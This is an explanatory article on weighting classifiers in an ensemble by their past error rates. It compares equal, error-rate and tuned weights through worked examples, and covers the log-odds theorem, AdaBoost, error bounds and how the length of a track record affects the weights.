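# Weighting classifiers by their past error rates, compared with equal and tuned weights

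## What does it mean to weight classifiers by their past error rates?

A classifier is any rule, model or person that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include a spam filter and a doctor who judges whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The class a classifier assigns to a case is its verdict. An ensemble is a set of classifiers whose outputs are merged into one. The simplest way to settle disagreements among its members is to take the majority verdict, but this counts a member that is nearly always right the same as one that is barely more accurate than a coin toss. Error-rate weighting instead uses a fixed formula to set each member's weight from how often it has been wrong.

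A classifier's error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong, and its accuracy is one minus that. The true error rate is unknown, so people estimate it from past cases with known answers. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) estimates the accuracy of a classifier that was right k times out of m as k/m.

The scheme is in everyday use. For example, *Novel hybrid protein scaffold gap filling using weighted machine learning ensemble* (2026) combines three models built from decision trees to fill gaps in protein sequences, and bases each model's weight on its accuracy on a set of validation cases. The ensemble got 95.41% of those cases right, against 95.29% for its best member, a gain of about one case in 800. Using the same cases to set the weights and measure the accuracy tends to make the result look a little better than it is.

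### What there is to combine

Classifiers differ in how much information they output. *Combining Label Outputs*, a textbook chapter on merging classifiers, starts with the class label alone. Every classifier can output a label by definition, but the label doesn't indicate the classifier's confidence. Some classifiers can also rank the classes by plausibility or give each one a numerical score.

An ensemble can merge its members' verdicts by adding up the weight behind each class and picking the class with the most. If every weight is 1, this is a majority vote. It can also average the members' probabilities, with or without weights, and the two methods can give different answers. Suppose three members put the chance of a fracture at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Their verdicts are two to one against a fracture, but their average probability is 0.57, so averaging leads the ensemble to report a fracture.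 Wu and Ding (2021), in *A Dataset-Level Geometric Framework for Ensemble Classifiers*, use the common names for these methods, hard voting and soft voting. Large, Lines and Bagnall (2019), in *A probabilistic classifier ensemble weighting scheme based on cross-validated accuracy estimates*, argue that the choice matters most in small ensembles. They reason that an average of 500 verdicts is already fairly stable, while ignoring how sure each member was wastes information when there are only five.

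The idea of weighting by past errors also applies to forecasts of quantities, such as inflation or next month's passenger numbers. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the individual forecasts. An error rate makes little sense here because practically every forecast is off by some amount, so past error is usually measured by the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes.

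### Why a vote can beat its voters

Suppose three classifiers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so one being wrong doesn't change the chances that the other two are wrong. The majority is right when at least two of them are.

- All three right: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343.
- Exactly two right: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and since any of the three can be the odd one out, 3 × 0.147 = 0.441.

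A majority vote of three independent classifiers, each 70% accurate, is right 78.4% of the time. The vote is wrong only when at least two members err on the same case, which happens less often than any one member errs. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, calculate that accuracy rises to 83.7% with five such members, 87.4% with seven and 90.1% with nine. Three members that are each 60% accurate reach 64.8%.

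The result of this calculation depends on the classifiers making their errors independently. Three identical classifiers make the same mistakes, so their vote is exactly as good as any one of them. Real ensembles usually fall between these two cases, but occasionally one does better than independent classifiers would because its members' mistakes overlap less than they would by chance.

### Three schemes on one table

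Weighting classifiers by their past error rates doesn't help if they are all equally good, so this small example, which can be checked by hand, uses five classifiers of different quality. Each predicted repayment or default for the same ten past loans, whose outcomes are now known.

| Classifier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
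| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.9 |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.8 |
| C | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.7 |
| D | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.6 |
| E | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 0.6 |

Equal weights give a majority vote. It misclassifies loans 1 and 2, where C, D and E outvote the two best classifiers, and gets the other eight right.

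To base the weights on error rates, we can weight each classifier by its accuracy minus one half, which is its margin over a coin toss. Berend and Kontorovich analyse this formula for short track records. On loans 1 and 2, A and B now have a combined weight of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 against 0.4 for the other three, so the ensemble gets both right. It gets loan 3 wrong because A and C are both wrong and outweigh B, D and E by 0.6 to 0.5. The ensemble therefore gets nine out of ten loans right.

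The choice of weight formula can change the verdicts. The best weight for independent two-class voters is the log-odds weight, which is the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error rate. On these ten loans it produces the same verdicts as the margin over a coin toss. Raw accuracy, which Large and colleagues list as the standard weighted majority vote, does not. It gives A and B a combined weight of 1.7 against 1.9 for the three weaker members, who win loans 1 and 2 again, so the verdicts are the same as in an unweighted majority vote.

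Tuned weights are found by searching over all five weights at once for a set that makes the ensemble as accurate as possible on past cases. In this example, several sets classify all ten loans correctly. One gives A and B a weight of 2 each, D and E a weight of 1 each, and C a weight of 0.

| Scheme | A | B | C | D | E | What the data must supply | Past loans right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
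| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing | 8 of 10 |
| Error-rate weights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | five error rates, one at a time | 9 of 10 |
| Tuned weights | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | five weights, all together | 10 of 10 |

(Only the ratios within a row matter, so the rows need no common scale.)

C gets zero weight despite having a better record than D or E, because all three of its mistakes fall on loans that other members also got wrong, and the remaining four do better without it. Accounting for this overlap requires the members' joint record, so no formula that uses each member's record separately can do it.

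Tuned weights, however, always do at least as well as equal weights or error-rate weights on the cases they were fitted to, because the search includes both as candidates. This guarantee doesn't extend to an eleventh loan. If A and C predict repayment and B, D and E predict default, equal weights and tuned weights give default, while error-rate weights give repayment. The scores of 8, 9 and 10 don't settle which prediction to believe.

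The schemes generally differ in how much they must estimate from data. With n members, equal weights need no estimates. Error-rate weights need n, but each comes from one member's own record, so adding a member doesn't change the others' estimates. Tuned weights also need n, but these all depend on one another, so adding a member means refitting them all. For numerical forecasts, *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the weights with the smallest error variance, which uses the variance of every member's errors and the covariance of every pair. That is 15 quantities for five forecasters and 210 for twenty. Estimating each from a limited sample introduces some estimation error, which carries over into the weights.

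Stacking, a machine-learning version of tuned weights, trains a further model on the members' outputs to learn how best to combine them. This can go beyond fixed weights, for instance by giving one member more weight when another gives a particular answer. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (2011) points out that a majority vote, unlike stacking, requires neither cross-validation nor a second stage of learning.

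### Where the error rate comes from

A human forecaster's track record is honest almost by accident: the forecasts came before the outcomes. A trained model is different, because it has usually already seen the answers to the cases that lie nearest to hand, namely its training data. The extreme case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all its training cases and gives a new case the class of the most similar stored one. Tested on its own training data it finds each case itself in the store and scores 100%, however poor it is on anything new. (The log-odds weight for a 0% error rate is infinite, so this one member would silence all the rest.)

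Error rates measured on training data understate the errors of flexible models, which can memorise the data, far more than those of rigid ones. Weights based on these rates can therefore rank the members wrongly, favouring whichever memorises best. Measuring errors on held-out data, which the models did not train on, avoids this problem.

Holding cases back for testing leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when labelled cases are scarce. Cross-validation avoids this by reusing the data. With 1,000 labelled cases and ten folds, the cases are split into ten parts of 100. The model trains on nine parts and is tested on the tenth, and this repeats until each part has been the test set once. Each case has then been classified by a version of the model that was not trained on it, and the share classified wrongly is the cross-validated error rate. The final model is trained on all 1,000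 cases. Large and colleagues obtain their weights this way.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the cross-validated error rate is typically slightly too high, since each test model trained on 900 cases and the final one on 1,000. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population, not the error of the particular model in hand. They also find that the usual confidence intervals around the estimate can be much too narrow. These problems don't rule out weighting, but two members whose cross-validated error rates differ by a percentage point may well be equally good.

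In *The Meta-Learning Gap*, Maniar (2025) combined two time-series classifiers on ten large datasets. Maniar based the weights on training-set accuracy to save computing time, and conceded that this may overstate how reliable the classifiers are.

Tuned weights must be fitted to the classifiers' outputs on held-out folds, or the fit will give too much weight to classifiers that memorised their training data. If someone then tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest cross-validated error, that error is also too optimistic, because it was the lowest partly by luck. In an example from *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009), a classifier based on 23 genes had a minimum cross-validated error of 4.7% but an error of 8% on separate test data.

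### Juries and airline passengers

Two fields arrived at these schemes separately. The older is the theory of voting, which began with the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his theorem, which concerns a majority vote between two options, such as guilty or innocent. If the voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. The 78.4% above is an example with three voters, the smallest group in which a majority vote helps. Condorcet counted all votes equally, but in 1982 Nitzan and Paroush showed how to weight them when voters' competences differ and are known, which is where the log-odds weight comes from.

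The other line of work comes from economic forecasting. Wang and colleagues trace the averaging of people's guesses to Francis Galton, who in 1906 collected 787 estimates of an ox's weight at a competition and found that the middle one was within nine pounds of the truth. In 1963 Barnard compared two methods of forecasting airline passenger traffic, and a simple average of the two beat both. The econometrician Clive Granger recalls in *Combining Forecasts* (Granger, 2001) that the obvious next step was to ask whether a weighted combination would do better still. He and J. M. Bates took that step in a 1969 paper, reprinted in Granger (2001) as *The Combination of Forecasts*, by using each method's past errors to set its weight. They argued against simply keeping the better forecast because the discarded one nearly always contains some independent information.

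One of their examples can be used to compare all the schemes. It forecasts the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries from 1950 to 1965, once from a straight-line trend and once from an exponential one. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, reprints the errors. The squared errors total 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential. Tuned weights of 0.16 on the straight line and 0.84 on the exponential reduce the total to 78.8. Applied to the same errors, the simple average gives about 110, and weights in inverse proportion to each method's own squared errors (0.24 and 0.76) give about 81.

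Error-rate weights get most of the benefit here, and the simple average is worse than the better forecast alone. But the weights are calculated from the same sixteen years they are scored on, so a forecaster in 1950 could not have known them. Clements reports that correcting the exponential forecasts for their past bias, using only information available at the time, brings their total to 77.0 without combining them with any other forecast.

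Error-rate weights use information about which classifiers are more accurate, but estimating them introduces error. They do better than equal weights if the classifiers differ in accuracy by more than the noise in their track records. Unlike tuned weights, they ignore which classifiers fail together, so they need far less data. They do better than tuned weights if fitting the weights jointly adds more error than it removes by accounting for shared mistakes. Forecasters have been comparing error-rate weights with equal weights for half a century, and the simple average has so often beaten weights that should be better in theory that they call this the forecast combination puzzle.

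## What weight should a known error rate earn?

Suppose for now that every classifier's error rate is known exactly, so that we can choose a formula without also having to estimate the rates. The log-odds weight is then the best one for independent two-class voters. Nitzan and Paroush reached this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), where they were thinking of people with a common goal but unequal judgement, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), Shapley and Grofman credit Shapley with a proof in 1979 and add that the mathematics was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory. Their earliest reference is a 1961 Stanford thesis on making digital systems reliable through redundancy.

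### From Bayes' rule to a weighted vote

Suppose half of the X-rays in a set show a fracture, and a classifier that is right 90% of the time on X-rays with and without fractures reports a fracture in one of them. The chance of that report is 0.9 if the bone is broken and 0.1 if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two chances, so the odds of a fracture rise from 1:1 to 9:1.

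A classifier with accuracy p multiplies the odds of a fracture by p/(1 − p) if it reports one, and divides them by the same number if it doesn't. The factor is 9 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 1.5 for an accuracy of 0.6. If the classifiers err independently, their factors multiply. When a 0.9 classifier reports a fracture and two 0.6 classifiers disagree, the odds are 9 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of a fracture.

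Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each classifier adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the side it voted for, and the side with the larger total wins. In the example that is 2.20 for a fracture and 0.81 against. This is a weighted majority vote with log-odds weights. (The figures here use natural logarithms, but any base gives the same verdicts.)

No other way of merging the verdicts does better, including rules that aren't votes. For each possible pattern of verdicts, the weighted vote picks the class that is more probable given that pattern. A different rule must, for at least one pattern, pick a class that is no more probable, so it can't be right more often. Machine-learning researchers call the same rule naive Bayes, as Berend and Kontorovich (2015) do in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*.

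A classifier with 50% accuracy gets a weight of zero, because log(0.5/0.5) = 0. Below 50% the weight is negative, which, as *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out, amounts to reversing the classifier's vote. A classifier that is wrong 90% of the time is therefore as useful as one that is right 90% of the time, as long as its error rate is known.

A member's log-odds weight, like any error-rate weight, does not depend on the other members. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) highlights this property when it restates the theorem. Shapley and Grofman found it "quite counterintuitive". They resolve it by distinguishing a member's weight, which stays fixed, from its power to change the outcome, which depends on who else is voting.

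### Rare classes and lopsided errors

If the two classes aren't equally common, the odds don't start at 1 to 1, and the total must include the logarithm of the starting odds. Suppose one card payment in 100 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 99 and the total starts at −4.60. Two classifiers with accuracy 0.9 that both report fraud add only 4.39, so the chance of fraud is still only 45%. A third such report raises it to 88%. Shapley and Grofman describe this as requiring a special majority for the less likely option, without changing the individual weights.

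Unequal costs enter the total in the same way. If missing a fraud costs ten times as much as stopping an honest payment, the total for fraud rises by log 10 = 2.30, and two fraud verdicts are again enough to call the payment fraud.

A single accuracy figure also hides the difference between two kinds of error. A cautious fraud detector might raise a false alarm on only 1% of honest payments but miss 40% of frauds. Its "yes" is then strong evidence and its "no" is weak. Chair and Varshney worked out the weights for this case in 1986, for sensors that send yes-or-no decisions to a central unit. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), a study of bloodstream infection in newborns, uses their rule to merge several detectors:

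- A "yes" gets the weight log((1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate). For the cautious detector this is log(0.60/0.01) = 4.09.
- A "no" gets the weight log((1 − false-alarm rate) / miss rate), which is log(0.99/0.40) = 0.91.

With equally common classes, the same detector has an overall accuracy of 79.5%, which would give it a weight of 1.36 for either verdict. Using that single weight can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the detector reports "yes" and a second classifier, right 90% of the time on both classes, reports "no" with a weight of 2.20. The combined verdict is then "no", whereas separate weights for the detector's "yes" and "no" verdicts give "yes". "Yes" is the better answer, since the odds in its favour are 60 ÷ 9, or nearly 7 to 1.

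The rule is still a weighted vote. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) rearranges it so that each member has one weight, the sum of its "yes" and "no" weights, which counts only if the member votes "yes". The total must exceed a threshold that depends on all the members' error rates. The cautious detector's single weight is 5.00.

These rules are optimal only given the information in the verdicts, as *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) notes of the Chair–Varshney rule. If a classifier reports only "yes" or "no", no weighting can recover how confident it was in that verdict.

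### More than two classes

With several classes, a vote for one class is evidence against all the others, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the classifier's mistakes are spread among the wrong classes. Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2014), in *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles*, assume they are spread evenly. With c classes, a classifier then votes for class A with probability p if A is the true class and (1 − p)/(c − 1) if it is not. The log of the ratio of these probabilities gives the weight, log(p/(1 − p)) + log(c − 1). With two classes, the second term is zero, which leaves the ordinary log-odds weight.

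The extra term is the same for every member, so it narrows the relative gap between the weights of good and bad classifiers. With two classes, it takes six classifiers of accuracy 0.6 to overrule one of accuracy 0.9, since 2.20/0.41 is about 5.4. With ten classes the weights are 2.60 and 4.39, so two are enough. Two independent classifiers rarely pick the same wrong class out of nine, so their agreement is good evidence that they are right. A classifier with 40% accuracy also gets a positive weight with ten classes, where guessing would give 10%.

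Real classifiers don't spread their mistakes evenly. A program that reads handwritten digits confuses a 7 with a 9 far more often than with a 0. In *Online Mixture of Experts*, a study of voting among language models, Liu and Etesami (2025) note that the usual log-odds guarantee is for two outcomes and doesn't automatically carry over to more. Kuncheva and Rodríguez relax the assumption of evenly spread mistakes in two steps. Their "recall" version gives each classifier a separate accuracy for each class. Their full version uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each verdict for each true class.

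Each step requires more parameters. For ten classifiers and ten classes, their formulas need 20 for the weighted vote, 110 for the recall version and 1,010 for the confusion matrices. These counts include the ten class frequencies, which, they observe, users of the standard methods typically leave out, treating all classes as equally common. In simulations with independent classifiers and exact parameters, the more detailed rule was always more accurate. When they added 10% random noise to the labels after setting the parameters, the confusion-matrix rule was still best for small ensembles with few classes, but its accuracy collapsed when there were many classifiers and many classes.

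### Two ensembles

The theorem gives the best weights, but how much they help depends on the ensemble. For example, an ensemble might have five independent classifiers with accuracies 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, deciding between two equally common classes.

When the best member is right, a majority vote is also right if at least two of the other four members are, which happens 82.1% of the time. When the best member is wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, which happens 47.5% of the time. The majority is therefore right 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 78.6% of the time, compared with 90% for the best member alone.

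Weighting each classifier by its raw accuracy gives the same result as a majority vote, as it did for the ten loans. The best classifier and one other have a combined weight of 1.5, against 1.8 for the other three, so the best classifier's choice still wins only if at least two others vote the same way.

Log-odds weights give the best member 2.20 and the other four 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. The best member therefore decides every vote, and the ensemble is right 90% of the time. Even when the other four all vote against the best member, the odds are 9 to 5.06 that it is right. With two more members of accuracy 0.6, the weaker members could outvote the best one if they were unanimous, but the ensemble's accuracy would rise only from 90.0% to 90.1%.

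With accuracies of 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65, the log-odds weights are 1.10, 0.94, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.62. The strongest member counts nearly twice as much as the weakest, but the two strongest have a combined weight of 2.04 and the three weakest have 2.22. Any three members therefore outvote any two, so the weighted vote always gives the same result as an equal vote. Both are right 83.8% of the time, against 75% for the best member alone. Equal weights are optimal here, and using them doesn't require knowing any member's accuracy.

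The decisions a set of weights produces therefore depend only on which groups of members can outvote the rest. Shapley and Grofman call these groups winning coalitions, and show that very different weights can produce the same ones. For accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the optimal rule follows the two best members if they agree and otherwise follows the majority of the other three. Giving the best two 26% of the weight each produces this rule, and so does giving them 47% each, if the other three share the rest equally. The rule is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a majority vote.

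A small ensemble has few voting rules to choose from. If five members are ranked by accuracy, and a higher-ranked one never has less weight than a lower-ranked one, only seven different weighted voting rules are possible without ties. They range from letting the best member decide to a simple majority. With three members, only those two rules are possible. The best rule can therefore change abruptly when an accuracy changes slightly. In Shapley and Grofman's example, the members have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best rule is to follow the third, which is right 70% of the time. If the first member's accuracy rises to 0.65, a majority vote becomes best and is right 71.9% of the time. Only the first member's weight changes, and it changes smoothly.

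*Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* (1986) gives a test for whether a majority vote is optimal, written as inequalities between the weights. For an odd number of members with accuracies above one half, the only comparison needed is whether the smallest possible majority, made up of the least accurate members, has at least as much log-odds weight as everyone else combined. If it does, a majority vote is optimal.

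Ensembles of similar models are likely to pass this test or come close. When Kuncheva and Rodríguez trained 100 decision trees on each of 73 benchmark datasets, majority voting averaged 83.01% accuracy and voting with log-odds weights averaged 83.03%. Trees trained the same way tend to be about equally accurate, so weighting their votes has little effect, though Kuncheva and Rodríguez thought that noisy estimates, and possibly dependent errors, had blurred the differences between their rules.

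### The formulas people use

Practitioners often use simpler formulas than log-odds. Some weight by accuracy itself, or by accuracy minus one half. Large and colleagues raise accuracy to the fourth power, though they apply the weights to probabilities instead of verdicts. Others weight by the inverse of the error rate, adapting the forecasters' habit of weighting by the inverse of squared error. In the table, each formula is applied to verdicts from three of the ensembles above, and ties are settled by a coin toss.

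| Weight | Weight at 0.9 ÷ weight at 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68, 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 78.6% | 87.7% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 78.6% | 90.2% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy minus one half | 4 | 89.5% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| Inverse error | 4 | 89.5% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy to the fourth power | 5.1 | 90.0% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| Log-odds | 5.4 | 90.0% | 92.7% | 83.8% |

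Weighting by raw accuracy gives a flawless classifier only twice the weight of one that guesses by coin toss, so three coin-tossers that agree can outvote it. Raising accuracy to a power increases the ratio but still gives coin-tossers some weight. With the fourth power, four coin-tossers that agree outvote a classifier that is right 70% of the time, by 0.250 to 0.240. Accuracy minus one half and log-odds both give coin-tossers zero weight.

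Near 50% accuracy, the log-odds weight is almost exactly 4 × (accuracy − 0.5). At an accuracy of 0.6 the two figures are 0.41 and 0.40, but the gap grows as accuracy rises, to 2.20 against 1.60 at 0.9 and 4.60 against 1.96 at 0.99. Weighting by accuracy minus one half therefore gives highly accurate members too little weight. Suppose one member is right 99.9% of the time and two are right 90% of the time. With log-odds weights, the first member's vote always decides the outcome, and the ensemble errs on 0.1% of cases. With accuracy minus one half, the other two can outvote it, and the error rate is 1.0%.

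That is ten times as many errors, but the difference is less than one percentage point. Berend and Kontorovich searched numerically for the ensemble on which the simpler formula loses the most and were surprised by how small the loss was. They conjecture that it never exceeds 1/16, or 6.25 percentage points. An ensemble of one member that is never wrong and two that are right 76% of the time comes near this limit. The two have a combined weight of 0.52 against the first member's 0.50, so they outvote it when both are wrong, which happens on 5.8% of cases. As their accuracy falls towards 75%, the loss approaches 1/16.

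Inverse error has the opposite weakness: it gives the most accurate members too much weight. The weight is roughly a member's odds of being right, and the vote adds these odds, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies them. A member with accuracy 0.99 gets a weight of 100, and one with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of 10, so ten of the weaker members would have to agree to tie with the stronger one. Under Bayes' rule three are enough to outvote it, since their combined odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, against 99 to 1.

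Each of these formulas is optimal for some ensembles, because different sets of weights can have the same winning coalitions. Shapley and Grofman state that log-odds weights, up to a common scale, are the only weights that can be set for each member separately and still be optimal in every ensemble.

### AdaBoost's weights

A nearly identical formula appears in AdaBoost, a widely used algorithm by Freund and Schapire that builds an ensemble one classifier at a time. It trains a simple classifier with all training cases equally important, increases the importance of the cases that classifier got wrong, trains the next classifier, and repeats. The final prediction is a weighted vote. Lecture notes by Winston and Ortiz give a classifier's weight as half of log((1 − E)/E), where E is its error rate on the training cases, with each case counted according to its importance when that classifier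 was trained.

If the first classifier gets three of ten cases wrong, E is 0.3 and its weight is half of log(7/3), or 0.42. AdaBoost multiplies the importance of each misclassified case by e^0.42, divides that of the others by the same number, and rescales them all to total 1. Each of the three misclassified cases now has an importance of 1/6, and each of the other seven has 1/14. The three and the seven each add up to one half, so the first classifier does no better than chance on the new importances, and the next one has to classify some cases differently to beat it.

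The weight is chosen to reduce training error, without assuming independence. Lecture notes from Columbia University show that the ensemble's training error can't exceed its average exponential loss, a penalty that is at least 1 for every misclassified case and shrinks as the vote for the right class becomes more decisive. Each round multiplies this loss by (1 − E)e^(−a) + Ee^a, where a is the new classifier's weight. This factor is smallest when a is half the log-odds, and it then equals 2√(E(1 − E)). If E were 0.3 in every round, the factor would be 0.917, and after 50 rounds the training error would be at most 1.3%.

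The factor of one half doesn't affect the ensemble's decisions, since it applies to every member. The important difference is that E depends on the earlier classifiers' errors. If the training procedure returned the same classifier twice in a row, the second copy would have an E of exactly 0.5 and get a weight of zero. The log-odds formula, applied to each copy's ordinary error rate, would count the same predictions twice. Because AdaBoost's weight depends on a classifier's place in a particular sequence, it would be a mistake to reuse it in another ensemble as a measure of the classifier's general reliability.

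Berend and Kontorovich call the resemblance to AdaBoost striking but stress that AdaBoost trains its members on labelled cases, whereas their experts are fixed. They don't rule out a deeper connection. Kuncheva and Rodríguez mention that Freund and Schapire offered a probabilistic justification of the two-class weights, much like the derivation from Bayes' rule.

### How often is the best vote wrong?

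The exact error rate of the optimal vote is a sum over every pattern of verdicts. Each pattern has some probability of occurring together with each class. The vote picks the class with the larger probability, so the smaller probability counts toward the error rate. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (2024) proves this formula for members with different false-positive and false-negative rates and for classes of unequal frequency. Five members have only 32 patterns, but fifty have more than 10^15, so a shortcut is useful.

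Berend and Kontorovich's shortcut is a single number they call the committee potential, written Φ. To get it, multiply each member's log-odds weight by its accuracy minus one half, and add up the results:

Φ = Σ (p − ½) log(p/(1 − p))

On average, the weight behind the correct class exceeds the weight behind the wrong one by 2Φ. The vote fails when this lead is zero or negative. Berend and Kontorovich show that the variance of the lead is at most 4Φ, so its standard deviation is at most 2√Φ, and the average lead is at least √Φ standard deviations above zero. A larger potential Φ therefore makes failure rarer.

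They prove two bounds on the error rate of the optimal vote:

- It is at most exp(−Φ/2).
- It is at least 3 / (4 × [1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)]).

These bounds are too loose to be useful in practice for small ensembles. The ensemble with accuracies 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 has a potential of 1.04, so the bounds put its error rate between 0.16% and 59%, and the true rate is 10%. The bounds improve slowly as ensembles grow. For 100 independent members with accuracy 0.6, the potential is 4.05 and the upper bound is 13%, while the true error rate is about 2%. With 1,000 such members, the upper bound is under two in a billion. Their paper leaves open the problem of finding a formula in Φ that gives the error rate up to a constant factor. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* raises the constant in an earlier lower bound from 0.25 to 0.36.

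The potential is more useful for comparing members. A member with accuracy 0.6 adds 0.041 to it, while one with accuracy 0.9 adds 0.88, nearly 22 times as much, though its voting weight is only 5.4 times as large. The difference is greater because the potential multiplies each member's weight by the amount its accuracy exceeds one half.

It also shows that a growing ensemble's error rate goes to zero only if the potential grows without limit. Adding members that are each better than a coin toss doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the first member's accuracy is one half plus 1/3, the second's is one half plus 1/4, the third's is one half plus 1/5, and so on. Their contributions to the potential shrink so fast that it never rises above about 1.7, and the lower bound keeps the error rate away from zero however many members join.

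## How long a track record do the weights need?

The formulas so far need each member's true accuracy, but all anyone has is a track record, and a short record can mislead. A classifier that is right 80% of the time won't get exactly 80 of every 100 cases right. If the cases are independent, its measured accuracy typically misses the true one by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / m)

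A classifier's measured accuracy over m past cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is its true accuracy. For a true accuracy of 80% and 100 cases, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. The measured accuracy will be between 76% and 84% in about two-thirds of such records, and outside 72% to 88% in about one in twenty. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

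The measured gap between two classifiers' accuracies includes the sampling error of both. Suppose one is right 80% of the time and another 75%, and each is scored on its own 100 test cases. Their standard errors are 0.040 and 0.043, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.040² + 0.043²) = 0.059. That is larger than the true gap of 0.05, so the weaker classifier gets the better score about one time in five (counting a tie as half). Reducing this to one time in twenty takes about 380 cases per classifier, or about 8,800 if the true accuracies are 80% and 79%.

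Testing two classifiers on the same cases helps, because a run of hard cases then lowers both scores. If exactly one of them is right on only 15% of the cases, the weaker one scores higher about one time in ten. Rankings based on 100 cases are therefore still shaky, which is a reason not to drop classifiers for a poor score. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares two ways to use a fixed set of labelled cases with a panel of language models that act as judges. Adjusting the whole panel's outputs to match the known answers usually worked better than ranking the judges by accuracy and dropping the worst.

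### Perfect records

Sampling error in a classifier's past accuracy has a larger effect on its log-odds weight when the classifier is very accurate. The weight's standard error is roughly 1/√(mp(1 − p)), where m is the number of past cases and p is the accuracy. With 100 past cases, a classifier with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41, give or take 0.20. At 95% accuracy the weight is 2.94, give or take 0.46, and at 99% it is 4.60, give or take 1.0. The 99% classifier makes about one mistake per 100 cases, but by chance it could make none, one or two, which would give it a weight of infinity, 4.60 or 3.89.

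So the precision of a good classifier's weight depends more on how many mistakes the classifier has made than on how many cases it has seen. Berend and Kontorovich prove a guarantee of the same form. For 95% confidence that the weights of five members all lie within 0.5 of their true values, their formula requires about 540 expected mistakes per member, which is 2,700 past cases at 80% accuracy. This is a worst-case bound, and the standard-error formula suggests that about 170 cases would be enough.

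Very short records do the most damage. A classifier that is right 60% of the time gets five out of five past cases right 8% of the time. In an ensemble of five such classifiers, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is one in three. The log-odds formula gives that classifier an infinite weight, so it overrules the other four even though it is no more accurate. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) raises the same problem and suggests replacing the log-odds with a linear approximation, which can't become infinite.

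Berend and Kontorovich point out that a classifier can get an infinite weight either because its record is too short or because it really is almost always right, in which case the weight does no harm. A perfect record doesn't show which explanation is right. Even a classifier with a true error rate of 3% would make no mistakes in 100 cases about one time in twenty.

### Three ways to turn a record into a weight

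Berend and Kontorovich analyse three formulas for a classifier that was right on k of m past cases. For a classifier that was right on nine out of ten, they work as follows:

- **Accuracy minus one half** gives k/m − ½ = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. They propose it for short records.
- **Plug-in log-odds** puts the measured accuracy into the optimal formula as if it were the true one, which gives log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. They propose it for long records.
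- **The Bayesian weight** is log((a + k)/(b + m − k)), where a and b describe what we believed about the classifier before seeing its record. With a = b = 1, it is log(10/2) = 1.61.

The numbers a and b act like extra past cases, where a is the number of right answers and b is the number of wrong ones. Setting both to 1 treats every accuracy between 0 and 100% as equally likely beforehand. The extra cases keep the weight finite and matter less as the real record grows.

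| Past record | Accuracy minus one half | Plug-in log-odds | Bayesian weight (a = b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 1.61 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.50 | infinite | 2.40 |
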